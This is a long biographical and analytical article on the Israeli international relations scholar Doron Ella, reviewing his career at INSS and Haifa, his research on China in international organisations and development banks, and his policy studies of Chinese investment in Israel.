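# Doron Ella: an Israeli scholar of China's foreign policy, investment and role in international institutions

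## Training, posts and the years at INSS

Doron Ella is an Israeli scholar of international relations who studies China's foreign policy, its conduct in international organisations such as the World Bank, and its trade and investment abroad, including in Israel. Since 2022 he has taught in the international relations department of the University of Haifa. Before that he spent six years as a researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute linked to Tel Aviv University. He wrote his policy studies during those years.

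Ella is no longer an INSS researcher, though readers often meet him as one. His CV, from about 2022, dates his INSS post to 2016–2022 and the start of his Haifa post to 2022. There is no sign that he later returned to INSS. In August 2026, the University of Haifa's faculty page described his doctorate, postdoctoral fellowships and current job, and mentioned INSS only as the publisher of older studies.

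The same page lists him as a lecturer, the first regular academic rank in Israeli universities, which Ella himself translates as "Lecturer (Assistant Professor)". The page seems out of date, so he may have been promoted since then. Its publication list still shows an article from a 2025 journal issue as a 2024 advance online release.

### Training

Ella received nearly all of his formal education at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He took a BA there in international relations and Asian studies (2007–2010, magna cum laude), specialising in China, and then an MA in the same fields (2011–2014). The author note in *Israel-China Relations* (Orion and Lavi, 2018), an INSS collection to which he contributed a chapter, describes the MA as an individual program for outstanding students. During his MA, he spent 2013–2014 at Peking University on advanced Chinese studies.

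He began his doctorate in international relations in 2015 and finished it in February 2020. Yoram Haftel and Galia Press-Barnathan, both of the Hebrew University, supervised it, and the committee included Alexander Thompson of Ohio State University and Kai He of Griffith University in Australia. The dissertation, *Categorization in International Organizations*, examines how such organisations sort their member states into groups with different rights and duties, and China's place in that sorting. The Hebrew University's record gives the subtitle as "China and the International Liberal Order", while Ella's CV gives it as "China in the International Institutional Order".

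Ella then held two postdoctoral fellowships. In 2020–2021 he was a Halbert fellow at the Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy in Toronto, with a $40,000 grant and the political scientist Mark Manger as his sponsor. In 2021–2022 he was back in Jerusalem as a fellow at the Hebrew University's Leonard Davis Institute for International Relations, with Haftel as his sponsor.

Ella continued to work with these people. In 2022 he listed six working papers, including one with Manger on why governments screen foreign investment in advanced technology, another with Haftel and Stephanie Hofmann on China's strategies in international organisations during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a third with Press-Barnathan on China's rise as seen through film and television. None of the six appears under its working title in Haifa's list of his publications, but that list lags, so their absence doesn't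 show that he dropped them.

### Editing, teaching and grants

From 2015 to 2020, the years of his doctorate, Ella was editor in chief of *Politika*, an Israeli journal of political science and international relations that the Davis Institute publishes. This is an unusual job for a doctoral student, and he was handling other scholars' manuscripts before most of his own had been published. He has also refereed for *International Studies Review*, *Public Administration* and *Global Policy*.

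Ella taught introductory international relations to foreign students at the Hebrew University's Rothberg International School from 2014 to 2017. From 2017 to 2022 he taught at the university itself, where he designed "China in the International Arena", a compulsory course for students who combine international relations with Asian studies. Between 2017 and 2020 he also advised undergraduates taking that combination and chaired a forum where scholars and ambassadors lectured on current Asian affairs about every two months.

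The largest of his earlier awards was the $20,000 Stephen Robert Memorial Prize for excellence in international relations, which he won in 2015. In 2013 he won a university prize for junior teaching staff and a small merit scholarship in Asian studies. The University of Haifa also lists two more recent entries, "CCLP 2022" and "ISF 2023". ISF usually stands for the Israel Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research.

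His stated research interests have widened over the same period. Around 2022 he listed Chinese foreign policy, international political economy, international organisations, investment screening (government review of foreign investments on security grounds) and China–Israel relations. His Haifa page adds cybersecurity, standardisation and relations between China and the United States. He had already written about cybersecurity in one of his 2022 working papers, co-written with Amit Sheniak, which dealt with China's data and cybersecurity laws as a means of gaining influence abroad.

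### Languages and methods

Ella is a native speaker of Hebrew and rates his English as near native. He claims "professional working proficiency" in Chinese, a phrase that matches level three on the five-level scale the US government uses for its own staff. That is enough to read policy documents and official media in the original. His listed methods include discourse analysis in Chinese, the close study of how speakers and writers frame an issue. Reading the originals matters because Chinese officials do not always address domestic and foreign audiences in the same way, and a scholar who depends on translations sees mostly what is meant for foreigners.

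Not everything he writes draws on this skill. *China's Information Warfare* (Ella and Henig-Hadar, 2019), a Hebrew article about Chinese influence operations, states that it relies on news sources and official reports, and the great majority of its footnotes cite English-language newspapers, journals and think tanks. Ella does not list Arabic among his languages, and he worked with a co-author, Ofir Winter, when he wrote about how Egyptian officials talk about China's economic model.

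His other qualitative methods are archival research and the comparison of "most similar" cases, which are alike in most respects but differ in outcome. Any other difference between the cases is then a possible explanation for the outcome. The comparison suits subjects with few cases, such as large development banks, but it cannot easily separate two explanations that vary together.

Ella lists the standard regression tools among his quantitative methods. Ordinary least squares estimates how a numerical outcome, such as a sum invested, changes with other factors. Logistic regression does the same for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a state has a screening law. He also works with panel data, which follow the same countries or organisations over several years, so that a researcher can compare each one with its own past. The most recent technique on his list is the causal random forest,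 a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees to estimate how the effect of one factor differs from case to case. All of these methods need many comparable observations. Researchers can use them to test claims about international organisations in general, or about investment screening across dozens of states, but they are much less useful for explaining a single decision in Beijing.

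### INSS, its China program and the Glazer Center

INSS was founded in 2006, when it absorbed the older Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. Its statement of purpose, printed in the collection by Orion and Lavi, says it aims to conduct basic research of the highest academic standard on the national security of Israel, the Middle East and the international system, and to contribute to public debate and government work on questions that are, or ought to be, on Israel's security agenda. It writes for decision-makers, the defence establishment, people who shape public opinion, academics who work on security, and interested members of the public. The institute says it is strictly impartial and that the opinions in its publications are their authors' own, so a study by Ella from these years does not commit the institute to its views.

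The China program began before Ella joined it. Bar-Ilan University credits Yoram Evron, now one of its professors, with founding and first running the program. During Ella's years, its leaders came mostly from the army and the diplomatic service. Matan Vilnai, a retired general and former Israeli ambassador in Beijing, became head of the program in January 2017. Assaf Orion, a retired brigadier general who had led the strategic division of the Israeli army's planning directorate, directed its research. In the preface to the 2018 collection, Orion describes the program's purpose as building knowledge of Israel–China relations to support policy, with practical recommendations for policymakers. The program also sent recommendations directly to officials in the prime minister's office, to the ministries of foreign affairs, defence and the economy, and to the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

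Orion argued that Israel would struggle to sustain a useful China policy without a revolution in its knowledge of modern China. As a doctoral student who read Chinese and studied international organisations, Ella had expertise that a former officer or ambassador might lack. But he now had to draw conclusions for Israel, which his academic work did not require.

INSS and the Diane and Guilford Glazer Foundation, an American philanthropy, set up the Glazer Israel-China Policy Center in 2022 as a national hub for policy research on Israel-China relations. Ella left INSS the same year, so he overlapped with the Center for some months at most, and no source mentions him holding a post there. His CV lists only "China program".

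The confusion is understandable, because the name Glazer was attached to his work well before 2022. The foundation was already funding the older program, and Orion thanked it in 2018 for its continuing support. A footnote to the article by Ella and Henig-Hadar lists Ella as a researcher and "Glazer scholar" in the Israel-China Program, meaning he held a scholarship from the same donor.

The INSS website adds to the confusion because it has relabelled older work with the Center's name, including his 2016 chapter on China's Middle East policy, which appeared six years before the Center existed. In INSS's *China-Israel relations Archives*, a list of people connected with the subject, the Center's name appears beside entries from as early as 2013, including one for Oded Eran, a former head of the institute who died in 2023. Ella is not on the list, which fits his departure but proves little,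 since the list is clearly not a complete record of past staff. There was continuity in personnel, however, as Orion now directs the Center and Galia Lavi, who edited the 2018 collection with him, is deputy director.

### Three kinds of work

Ella publishes journal articles, policy studies, and short briefs and columns, which differ in who reviews them before publication and who he expects to read them.

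By the end of 2025 he had published four articles in peer-reviewed international journals, in 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2025, each about thirty pages long. Other specialists review such articles before publication and can ask for changes or advise rejection. The readers are mainly scholars, so an article has to set out a theory, say what evidence would count against it, and relate it to earlier studies. The most recent, *Complex cooptation* (Ella and Press-Barnathan, 2025), is about how long a deal between China and the World Bank can last once China has other institutions to turn to. It appeared in *Contemporary Security Policy*, which ranked seventh of 165 international relations journals in the citation ranking quoted on the Haifa page. The journals that published the first three articles were near the middle of their rankings. These rankings measure how often other authors cite a journal as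 a whole and are a poor guide to any single article.

Ella's policy studies are chapters in INSS collections, stand-alone INSS reports, and articles in two periodicals, *Strategic Assessment* and the Hebrew-language *Intelligence in Theory and Practice*. He lists eight, from 2016 to 2021, separately from his refereed articles. Most of the chapters and periodical articles are ten or twelve pages long. The exception is a comparison of how states regulate foreign investment, a single study of nearly thirty pages that came out in Hebrew in 2018 and in English in 2019. INSS decides for itself what deserves public attention, and its statement of purpose does not commit it to using outside referees. A policy study can therefore respond to events much faster than a journal article, and it can end in advice to a government, but fewer disinterested readers have tested its argument before publication.

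Ella wrote all eight while he was a doctoral student and then a postdoctoral fellow, some with colleagues from the program, and he kept the INSS post through his year in Toronto. The 2016 chapter has four authors, with Orion named first, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is Ella's own thinking.

The briefs and columns are the shortest pieces and the most widely read. INSS published two briefs on Egypt in 2019, *The Protests in Egypt* and *The Chinese Development Model*, the second written with Winter. Since 2021 Ella has also written regularly on Chinese foreign policy for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. An editor rather than a panel of specialists approves these pieces, often within days of the event that prompted them, and they have little room to describe method. His CV lists the column as a post but doesn't include individual columns or briefs among his publications.

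## Studies of China in international organisations

Ella's dissertation is about the categorization of states, which also comes up in three of his four journal articles. Categorization matters because the group a state belongs to can determine how much it pays, how cheaply it can borrow and what commitments it has to make.

China is hard to place in any such scheme. It has one of the world's two largest economies, but its income per person is still well below that of rich countries, and a label that suited it in 1980 fits less well each year. Moving up a category means losing some support. In 1999 China lost access to the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries on the easiest terms, and eight years later it pledged money to the same fund. IDOS's *Competing visions, shifting power*, an analysis from a German development research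 institute, describes China as close to leaving the list of countries eligible for official development assistance, which is kept by the OECD, a club of mostly rich states. Politically, China still claims to be a developing country.

### Developed and developing parties in the climate talks

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, agreed in 1992, is the clearest example of how a category can create duties. The industrialised countries listed in its first annex, including much of the former Soviet bloc, are expected to lead in cutting emissions. The richer ones, listed in a second annex, must also help developing countries pay for climate action. Every other member, including China, is a "non-Annex I" party with lighter duties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding emission targets and developing countries none. There is no income threshold at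 which a country changes lists. China still had no target after it overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006.

Ella's first journal article, *China and the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2017), covers the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement of 2015. He finds that China and other members both used the convention's categories of developed and developing countries to strengthen their bargaining positions. China could refuse a binding target on the ground that the convention counted it as a developing country, and it could ally with more than a hundred others in the same group. Rich countries could answer that a treaty that exempted the largest emitter would achieve little.

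The Paris Agreement eased this dispute by letting every country set its own target and by referring to "developed" and "developing" countries without listing which countries are in each group. Developed countries still have a duty to provide finance. Ella describes the agreement as successful, binding and inclusive, although states are not legally obliged to meet their targets, only to submit them and report on them.

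Other scholars put more weight on how China sees itself. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists, argues that Beijing treats developing-country status as a matter of principle, tied to sovereignty, identity and leadership of the Global South, even where it is willing to give up the benefits. In September 2025, China said it would seek no new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations but continued to call itself a developing country. It would have had little reason to keep the label if it were only a means to lighter duties.

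Ella's account is consistent with some of this. A state that leads a large coalition has bargaining power whether or not it also claims exemptions, and IDOS reads China's claim as a deliberate strategy to anchor itself in such coalitions. Ella also finds other states using the categories against China, which a theory about Chinese identity would not explain. His argument is less able to explain why China was ready to accept any target by 2015. Slower growth and cheaper renewable energy, which had little to do with the convention's lists, had made that easier. The categories probably explain the form of the Paris deal better than they explain China's willingness to join it.

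### Why organisations sort their members

A study of one convention can't show whether categorization serves the same purpose in other organisations. In *Categorization in International Organizations* (2020), Ella used statistics to examine why some organisations officially categorize their members while others do not.

Ella's theory draws on the literature on rational design, which holds that states shape an organisation's rules to solve the problems they expect in working together. He focuses on defection, in which a member breaks the rules or leaves because it finds them too burdensome. Ella expects categories to appear where members differ widely in their capabilities or in what they want. Founders can keep weaker states' cooperation by giving them a separate category with lighter terms instead of excluding them. He also expects categories where states are uncertain about the future,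 since a state that knows its category can better predict the burdens and benefits it will face. Finally, he expects them in highly institutionalised organisations with demanding obligations, because weak states find these hardest to meet.

To test this he built a dataset of 156 organisations founded between 1868 and 2015, covering 12 issue areas. The outcome is a yes-or-no variable: either the organisation officially categorizes its members or it does not. Some organisations sort states only by region, for instance to share out seats on a governing body. Ella calls this "nominal" categorization and models it separately. To compare members' capabilities he used economic output per person. He then estimated a logistic regression, which has roughly this form:

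log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × differences among members + b₂ × uncertainty + b₃ × depth of cooperation + controls

Here p is the probability that an organisation has categories. If b₁ is positive, the odds of having them rise as the members become more unequal, with the other factors held constant. The controls include the number of members, which might matter because large organisations tend to be more varied. In this sample, size and variety were only weakly correlated (about 0.13), and dropping the number of members from the model made little difference.

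Ella takes the results as support for his theory, but they give little support to the part about differences in states' preferences. A measure of these differences was not statistically significant in any of the four models to which he added it. The case for categories as a response to inequality therefore rests mainly on differences in wealth.

The sample also has weaknesses. Ella drew it from a standard database of 495 organisations and tried to balance regions and subjects, but he had to leave out organisations with missing information and says he did not achieve proper randomisation. If poorly documented organisations are also less likely to have formal categories, the estimates could be inaccurate. *Analyzing international organizations*, a study of how scholars define and count such bodies, adds that the usual measures mostly cover organisations with legally binding founding agreements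 and omit informal ones. Ella's findings may not extend to informal bodies such as the G20, where states have fewer formal duties to divide up.

The best-known rival account comes from Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, who treat international organisations as bureaucracies. E-International Relations' *Teaching International Organizations as Bureaucracies* explains their view that an organisation gains power by classifying the world and deciding what words such as "development" mean. Categories would then serve the staff at least as much as the member states. Part of Ella's evidence fits both theories equally, because highly institutionalised organisations usually have large bureaucracies. The link with unequal wealth among members is a better test, and it favours Ella, because a bureaucracy could gain from classifying its members whether or not they were equal.

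Neither theory has to be right about every organisation. States negotiated the climate convention's annexes before it had a permanent staff, while World Bank staff draw up the Bank's income groups. Ella's regression compares organisations with one another, so it cannot show what happens when one member outgrows its category, which is the problem China poses.

### Votes and vetoes in three development banks

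China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, so it did not have to fit into an institution designed by others. The bank was established in December 2015. Ella's third article, *Balancing Effectiveness with Geo-economic Interests in Multilateral Development Banks* (2021), compares its design with those of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank (ADB). He asks how far each feature helps a bank lend well and how far it serves the interests of the bank's largest shareholders.

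The second motive is clearest in the voting rules. Votes in these banks depend mainly on how much capital a member has subscribed, plus a small allotment split equally among all members. Most loans need only a simple majority, but a few decisions, such as changing the founding agreement, need a supermajority. If a decision requires a share q of all votes, any member with more than 1 − q can block it alone.

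| Bank | Largest voting shares (approximate) | China's share (approximate) | Votes needed to change the founding agreement | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank (main lending arm) | United States, 15–16% | 6% | 85% | The United States alone |
| ADB | Japan and the United States, 12.8% each | 5.4% | 75% | Japan and the United States together |
| AIIB | China, 26.5% | 26.5% | 75% | China alone |

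In the AIIB the threshold is 75 per cent of the vote, so China can block a change alone with its share of about 26.5 per cent. The United States has a much smaller share of the World Bank's votes, but the threshold there is 85 per cent, so any share above 15 per cent is enough to block a change. The American share would be too small under the AIIB's rule, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the size of the share. The AIIB also requires two-thirds of its members to agree, which gives small states some protection against China but does not let them override its veto.

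China can also use its veto to stop other members from diluting its share by issuing new capital to themselves, because an increase in the AIIB's capital needs the same supermajority. But China cannot pass a decision alone, since it needs roughly another 24 per cent of the votes even for an ordinary majority.

Ella argues that the AIIB's founders tried to correct real faults they saw in the older banks, while also serving powerful creditors and making the new bank attractive to join. He concludes that power tends to matter more than effectiveness in the design of development banks, though designers sometimes combine the two. Powerful states can also take a feature meant to solve a practical problem and use it for their own economic and strategic ends.

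These motives are hard to tell apart in the case of policy conditions, the reforms a lender demands in return for a loan. The AIIB does not impose them. That appeals to governments that resent the World Bank's demands, and it suits China, which objects to interference in other states' affairs. But Ella also notes that others have offered a practical explanation: loans for roads or power stations need such conditions much less than other loans do.

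Categories are another example. The AIIB has no official system for classifying its members, so China has no formal classification in the bank it leads. In March 2019, however, an AIIB official told Ella that the bank unofficially relies on the World Bank's income groups when it approves loans. This is a single conversation, but it suggests the new bank still needed a classification and found it easier to borrow one than to argue about its own.

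That kind of borrowing also fits a different explanation of the AIIB, in which China aimed to reassure. The Obama administration lobbied its allies not to join, according to IGCC's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System*, and Western officials saw the bank as a rival to the World Bank. E-International Relations' *Contested Multilateralism as Credible Signalling* treats the AIIB's cooperation with the World Bank as a signal. China and its partners wanted more change in the older institutions than they got. Building their own bank showed that they had an alternative, and working with the World Bank showed that they did not mean to wreck the existing system. In American University's *If US attempts World Bank retreat, AIIB could step in* (2025), the political scientist Tamar Gutner calls the AIIB a paradox because it is tied to the rules of the liberal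 order but was created by an illiberal government.

Ella's comparison doesn't rule this out. A veto is a defensive power, and a state that wanted to reassure others could still insist on one. His choice of features also tilts the result somewhat, because he picked them partly for their political interest and their bearing on China's aims. A study of accounting rules or staff training might have found less politics. The comparison does establish that reassurance had limits, since China accepted many of the older banks' practices but kept the power to block changes to the AIIB's basic rules.

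### How other institutions unsettle a bargain

Ella's article with Press-Barnathan on "complex cooptation" examines how the AIIB, whatever China intended by it, changed China's position in the World Bank. In a cooptation bargain, established powers give a rising state a larger role in an institution in return for its support. *Trading privileges for support* (2019), an earlier theoretical study, presents such bargains as a way for institutions to adapt when power shifts from states like the United States and Britain to states like China and India.

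Beijing took over Taiwan's seat at the World Bank in 1980. Over the next two decades, Chinese local governments and state-owned companies drew heavily on the Bank's money and technical advice. In return, the Bank gained a very large member willing to work within its rules.

To see why such a deal might last, suppose that only the World Bank can give China what it wants. If China dislikes its small voting share, it can complain, but it cannot credibly threaten to go elsewhere, so the United States has little reason to concede anything. Now suppose that other institutions have overlapping tasks, which scholars call regime complexity. China can take a project to whichever bank offers the best terms (forum-shopping), try to move rule-making to a friendlier institution (regime-shifting), or found a new institution if no existing one suits it. Each option makes China less dependent on the original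 deal, so the established powers have to offer more to keep its support.

Ella and Press-Barnathan apply this argument to three periods. During the Cold War, China had few alternatives and was far weaker than the United States, and the deal was stable. After the Cold War there were more institutions, but they gave China only limited alternatives, and it could not shift rule-making to them effectively. For example, Japan and the United States have the largest votes in the ADB, which China joined in 1986, so China would have gained little by taking its demands there instead of to the World Bank. The AIIB was different because China could both shop and shift there. They conclude that the AIIB threatens the stability of the World Bank deal.

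The word "threatens" matters because China has not left the World Bank and the deal has not collapsed. Other scholars can check the first two periods against the historical record, but the third is partly a forecast.

The effect of complexity is also difficult to isolate, because China produced some of that complexity. *Trading privileges for support* finds that cooptation can become unstable through dynamics that the bargain itself sets off. On that view, China's frustration would have grown even without an alternative bank. In *The Multilateral World Order Post COVID-19*, a short essay from early in the pandemic, Ella wrote that China had been frustrated for a decade by American reluctance to give it more power in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If that frustration led China to found the AIIB, the new bank was partly a result of the deal's instability as well as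 a cause of it. The theory of complex cooptation allows for this, since it counts creating new institutions among a rising state's strategies.

China's state banks lent abroad on a large scale well before the AIIB opened, and China has become the largest sovereign creditor of development projects overseas. It could therefore already finance projects without the World Bank, but it lacked a multilateral institution that other governments would accept as legitimate. The AIIB probably strengthened China's bargaining power mainly by providing one.

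Other recent studies look for the source of change in one of the two states. Chin and Gallagher (2025), in *China and the Global Economic Order*, cover China's relations with the IMF and the World Bank from the 1980s to 2025 and find that China's approach evolved as it pursued several agendas of its own. Heinkelmann-Wild et al. (2024), in *The Cooptation Dilemma*, ask why the United States attacks the trade order that it helped to build, with examples ranging from public criticism to subversion and withdrawal. An American retreat could end the bargain even if China were content. Ella and Press-Barnathan accept that great-power rivalry influences whether states want a deal. They make the narrower and more defensible claim that the surrounding institutions determine what a state can do about it.

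A second bank does not always compete with the first. Schmidtke's (2025) discussion of Richard Clark's book *Cooperative Complexity*, in *Review*, is mainly about when lenders pool their money, staff and conditions and when they compete for clients. If the AIIB and the World Bank finance the same projects on the same terms, China gains less from having two banks to choose between. A record of which projects moved from one bank to the other, and on what terms, would test the complex cooptation argument better than the existence of the AIIB does.

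### The pandemic paper and newer work

COVID-19 came close to providing such a test because both banks had to respond to the same emergency at the same time. In his early essay, Ella suggested that China might take over leadership in some institutions, particularly United Nations agencies, four of which had Chinese heads at the time. It might also weaken others, such as the World Bank and the IMF, by building alternatives.

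The working paper he began with Haftel and Hofmann took up the question more systematically. In 2022 it was titled "Scoping for Influence", and Ella reported that it had been selected for a prospective special issue. In November 2024, Haftel presented what appears to be a later version, European University Institute's *Hedging for influence* (2024), at a seminar in Florence. The announcement names only Haftel, so it is unclear how much of this version is Ella's.

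Its findings are less dramatic than the possibility Ella had raised in the essay. In the World Bank, China moved between shallow support and shallow resistance, welcoming policies that helped the Global South while calling for institutional reform. In the AIIB, it cooperated deeply and championed a large expansion of the bank's mandate. The paper attributes the difference to China's far greater influence in the AIIB and to the AIIB's need, as a new bank, to prove its competence, whereas the World Bank already had a record and recognised expertise. This hedging fits the complex cooptation argument fairly well, because China used the freedom that a second bank gave it without trying to bring down the World Bank.

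Zaccaria (2023) gives the AIIB's own leadership more of the credit. He used official documents and 20 interviews with officials and experts to study the bank's response to the pandemic, and found that it partnered with other development banks to gain expertise and reach clients beyond its usual infrastructure work. The two accounts are compatible if China and the bank's managers both wanted the bank to expand, which is likely because both benefited. A case in which the managers wanted to expand and China objected would be better evidence of who was in charge.

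The paper seems to be unpublished. Hofmann (2024), in *Stephanie Hofmann CV*, lists other articles as forthcoming or conditionally accepted, but not this one. In April 2026 it was also missing from IUCC's *Doron Ella*, his profile on an Israeli research portal, where the newest entry was the article with Press-Barnathan. No journal article by Ella from later in 2025 or from 2026 has been found.

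## Policy studies of Chinese investment and trade with Israel

Four of Ella's eight policy studies are about Chinese investment in Israel or trade between the two countries. They came out between 2018 and 2021, while the Israeli government was deciding how far security concerns should limit a business relationship it had encouraged for years.

### How investment became a security question

Chinese companies bought stakes in Israeli start-ups, established firms and venture capital funds to get technology they could use at home. State-owned Chinese companies also competed for public works contracts, including at seaports, which handle almost all of Israel's foreign trade. In 2014 China Harbour won a tender to build a port at Ashdod. A year later Shanghai International Port Group, the only bidder, won the right to run a container terminal at Haifa for 25 years.

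Ella (2019), in *Regulation of Foreign Investments and Acquisitions*, gives several reasons for watching Chinese investors closely. Chinese companies have close ties to the ruling Communist Party, which had cells in more than 70 per cent of private firms in 2017, according to official figures. The "Made in China 2025" plan encouraged companies to buy and adapt foreign technology, so China competes with Israel as well as buying from it. Beijing also uses economic power for political ends. Ella's example is Greece, which vetoed an EU condemnation of China's human rights record after a Chinese state company took control of the port of Piraeus. The port deal may not have caused the veto, but cases like this worry governments.

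His remaining reason is China's rivalry with the United States, Israel's main ally. Washington had already forced Israel to cancel a sale of Phalcon radar aircraft to China, and Israel later set up a defence export agency to avoid a repeat. In INSS's *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel* (2026), Tomer Fadlon and Roy Ben Tzur date the newer pressure to the 2017 US National Security Strategy, which put competition with China at the centre of US priorities. American officials then raised concerns about Haifa port, mobile networks and Israeli high-tech.

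It is hard to tell how much this pressure influenced any one decision. In May 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, visited Israel and warned against Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. Days later an Israeli company won the contract for the Sorek 2 desalination plant over Hong Kong's Hutchison. The Israeli government said it had made the choice on price, while the media presented the decision as a surrender to Washington.

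### Four foreign systems and Ella's advice

Ella's 2019 text is the English version of his chapter in the Hebrew collection that Orion and Lavi edited in 2018. It compares Israel with Australia, the United States, Canada and Germany, using official documents, press reports and conversations with people in Israeli government bodies. The table gives those four countries' rules as he described them, but the United States has since tightened its rules.

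| Country | Who decides | Deals open to review | State-owned investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Finance minister, with advice from a review board | Stakes of at least 20% in companies worth over $252 million; farmland deals over $15 million | Lower thresholds and stricter criteria |
| United States | President, with advice from the Committee on Foreign Investment (CFIUS) | Foreign deals that may threaten national security | Longer investigation if a foreign government could gain control of essential assets |
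| Canada | Industry minister, or the cabinet on national security | Companies worth over $600 million; deals of any size that may threaten national security | Lower threshold of $354 million |
| Germany | Economics ministry, with government approval | Stakes above 25% by buyers from outside the EU that may threaten security or public order | No separate rule in Ella's account |

Israel had no such body. Each regulator oversaw its own field and judged deals mainly on financial grounds. When Chinese companies tried to buy the insurers Clal and Phoenix, the insurance commissioner stopped both deals because of the buyers' finances and corporate structure. Members of the Knesset opposed the Phoenix sale because they feared for the public's pensions under a Chinese owner.

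Civilian technology had even less oversight. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei bought Toga Networks, an Israeli developer of communications chips, in 2010 and admitted it only six years later. Israeli firms complained that Toga was luring away their best engineers. An investment review would not have prevented that, because recruiting staff is not an investment.

Ella proposes that Israel choose which deals to review by four criteria:

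- the size of the deal
- whether the investor is private, public or state-controlled
- how much of the sector the investor would hold
- what else the investor controls in the Israeli economy

He would start from Israel's law on government companies to define the interests at stake. The law already lists aims such as keeping essential services running and denying influence to hostile parties.

Ownership is a hard criterion to apply. Ella's tables label the Chinese conglomerate Fosun "hybrid" in one deal and state-owned in another. He also argues that China has no clear line between private and state companies. If he is right, a stricter rule for state-owned investors would miss many of the companies that worry him.

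Ella was open to alternatives to an Israeli version of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. A committee of several ministries could work under a government decision and give the relevant regulator an opinion that need not be legally binding. For state assets, the government could write security conditions into the tender. Ella wanted legislation to ensure that whichever body Israel chose weighed security alongside economic benefit. He also wanted the body to treat all countries alike and to consider possible harm to American interests. These last two aims are in tension, because American concerns are mostly about China.

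### The advisory committee of 2019

On October 30, 2019, Israel's security cabinet decided to set up an advisory committee on the national security aspects of foreign investment. *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel* (Ella, 2019), an INSS brief published three weeks later, explains how the committee was to work. A foreign company that wants to invest in finance, communications, infrastructure, transport or energy needs a regulator's approval. If the deal meets the criteria for review, the regulator may ask the committee for advice but does not have to, and the decision remains the regulator's. Senior officials from the finance and defence ministries and the National Security Council sit on the committee, and other ministries send observers. Deals that need no government approval, including most high-tech investment, never reach the committee.

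The English text of the cabinet decision, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a foreign entity by citizenship, residence and control. American and Chinese funds therefore both count as foreign, as Ella had advised.

The committee closely resembles the lighter of the models in his chapter, since it brings ministries together under a government decision and its advice does not bind the regulator. But Israel did not pass the legislation he wanted. In his brief, he also notes that Western committees advise senior politicians instead of regulators, and that investors in the West often must report their deals. Many countries also examine state-controlled investors automatically or at a lower threshold, and Israel had not announced whether it would.

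No source credits Ella with influencing the design. The cabinet decision refers to an earlier one of November 28, 2018, shortly before the Hebrew chapter came out, so ministers were probably already working on the question. Ella also spoke with officials during his research and may have heard of this option from them.

In the brief, Ella asked the government to define the sectors under review, look for ways to manage risk in high-tech, and keep politics out of the committee's work. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to support the committee. In a Hebrew article, *Intelligence and Foreign Direct Investments* (2020), he argues that Israel urgently needs a system of knowledge that can supply the committee with relevant intelligence in real time. Judging by the brief, this system would cover Chinese companies' formal and informal links to the party, the use of these companies for diplomatic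 ends, and China's five-year plans. A transport or energy regulator is unlikely to have this knowledge.

Since then the government has become stricter, mostly towards China. Iakimova (2024), in *Israel's Approach to Limitation of Foreign Investments*, finds that the committee has focused on Chinese deals, while Japanese and Indian investors have faced hardly any restrictions. She concludes that Israel has moved towards tighter control without fully copying the American system. In 2022 Israel and the United States agreed to hold a strategic dialogue on advanced technology.

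INSS reports that Chinese attempts to join light rail projects have run into obstacles, probably because of security screening, even where the government has announced no decision. Yet in 2025 Chinese firms signed contracts worth about 7 billion shekels to build power plants for the Israeli company Dalia Energy. Such work is still open to Chinese companies, perhaps because contractors do not own the plants they build.

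### Counting Chinese deals

By 2021, the debate about Chinese investment in Israel went well beyond what the available data could support. To measure that investment, Ella (2021), in *Chinese Investments in Israel*, built a database of 463 investments and acquisitions by companies from China and Hong Kong between 2002 and December 2020. He drew on the Israeli research firm IVC, the business database Crunchbase and press reports. For each deal he recorded the investor and its type of ownership, the Israeli company, the sector, the year and, where known, the price.

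Technology accounted for 449 of the deals but only about $9.1 billion of the $19.4 billion reported. Almost half of the technology money came from the $4.4 billion takeover of the mobile gaming company Playtika in 2016. Life sciences had the most technology deals (122), followed by software and IT (108), while chips and semiconductors had 39. State-owned companies made only about 5 per cent of all deals but supplied 53 per cent of the reported money, because they invested in ports, railways and other large projects.

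The 53 per cent figure is probably too high, because Ella knew the price of only 131 of the 449 technology deals, and private companies and funds made most of the others. He acknowledges that the true total invested in high-tech must be much larger than the one he recorded. The number of deals is therefore more reliable than the dollar totals.

On either measure, China was a smaller investor than the public debate suggested, with less than 10 per cent of the foreign capital invested in Israel. Ella attributed the American criticism to the kind of technology rather than the scale of the investment. He recommended that the government consider extending the review to some high-tech fields, such as chips and parts of life sciences and software. He also recommended that it prevent foreign governments from controlling strategic infrastructure, especially electricity and water.

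He found that technology deals peaked at 72 in 2018, fell to 38 in 2019 and recovered slightly to 45 in 2020. He attributed the decline to Chinese limits on taking capital abroad, the pandemic, and perhaps American pressure that made Israel less welcoming. He described a steady fall in reported sums after 2016, but his own chart shows the sums for technology deals rising from $214 million in 2017 to $586 million in 2019. The Israeli business site CTech led its coverage of the study with the decline. Ella wrote more cautiously that the peak appeared to have passed, but that two years were too short a period to establish that Chinese investment had stalled.

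The newest INSS figures settle the point. They combine IVC's count of deals with finance ministry data on the sums invested.

| Year | Deals | Chinese investment | Share of all foreign investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76 | – | – |
| 2019 | 40 | – | – |
| 2020 | 59 | $1.63 billion | 6.7% |
| 2021 | 47 | $470 million | – |
| 2022 | 42 | $343 million | about 1% |
| 2023 | 13 | $39 million | 0.12% |
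| 2024 | 19 | about $800 million | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 5 (incomplete) | – | – |

The summary of the INSS study gives the 2023 sum in shekels, but the main text gives it in dollars, which fits the percentage better. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from Chinese-owned Playtika's purchase of another games company, SuperPlay, for about $700 million.

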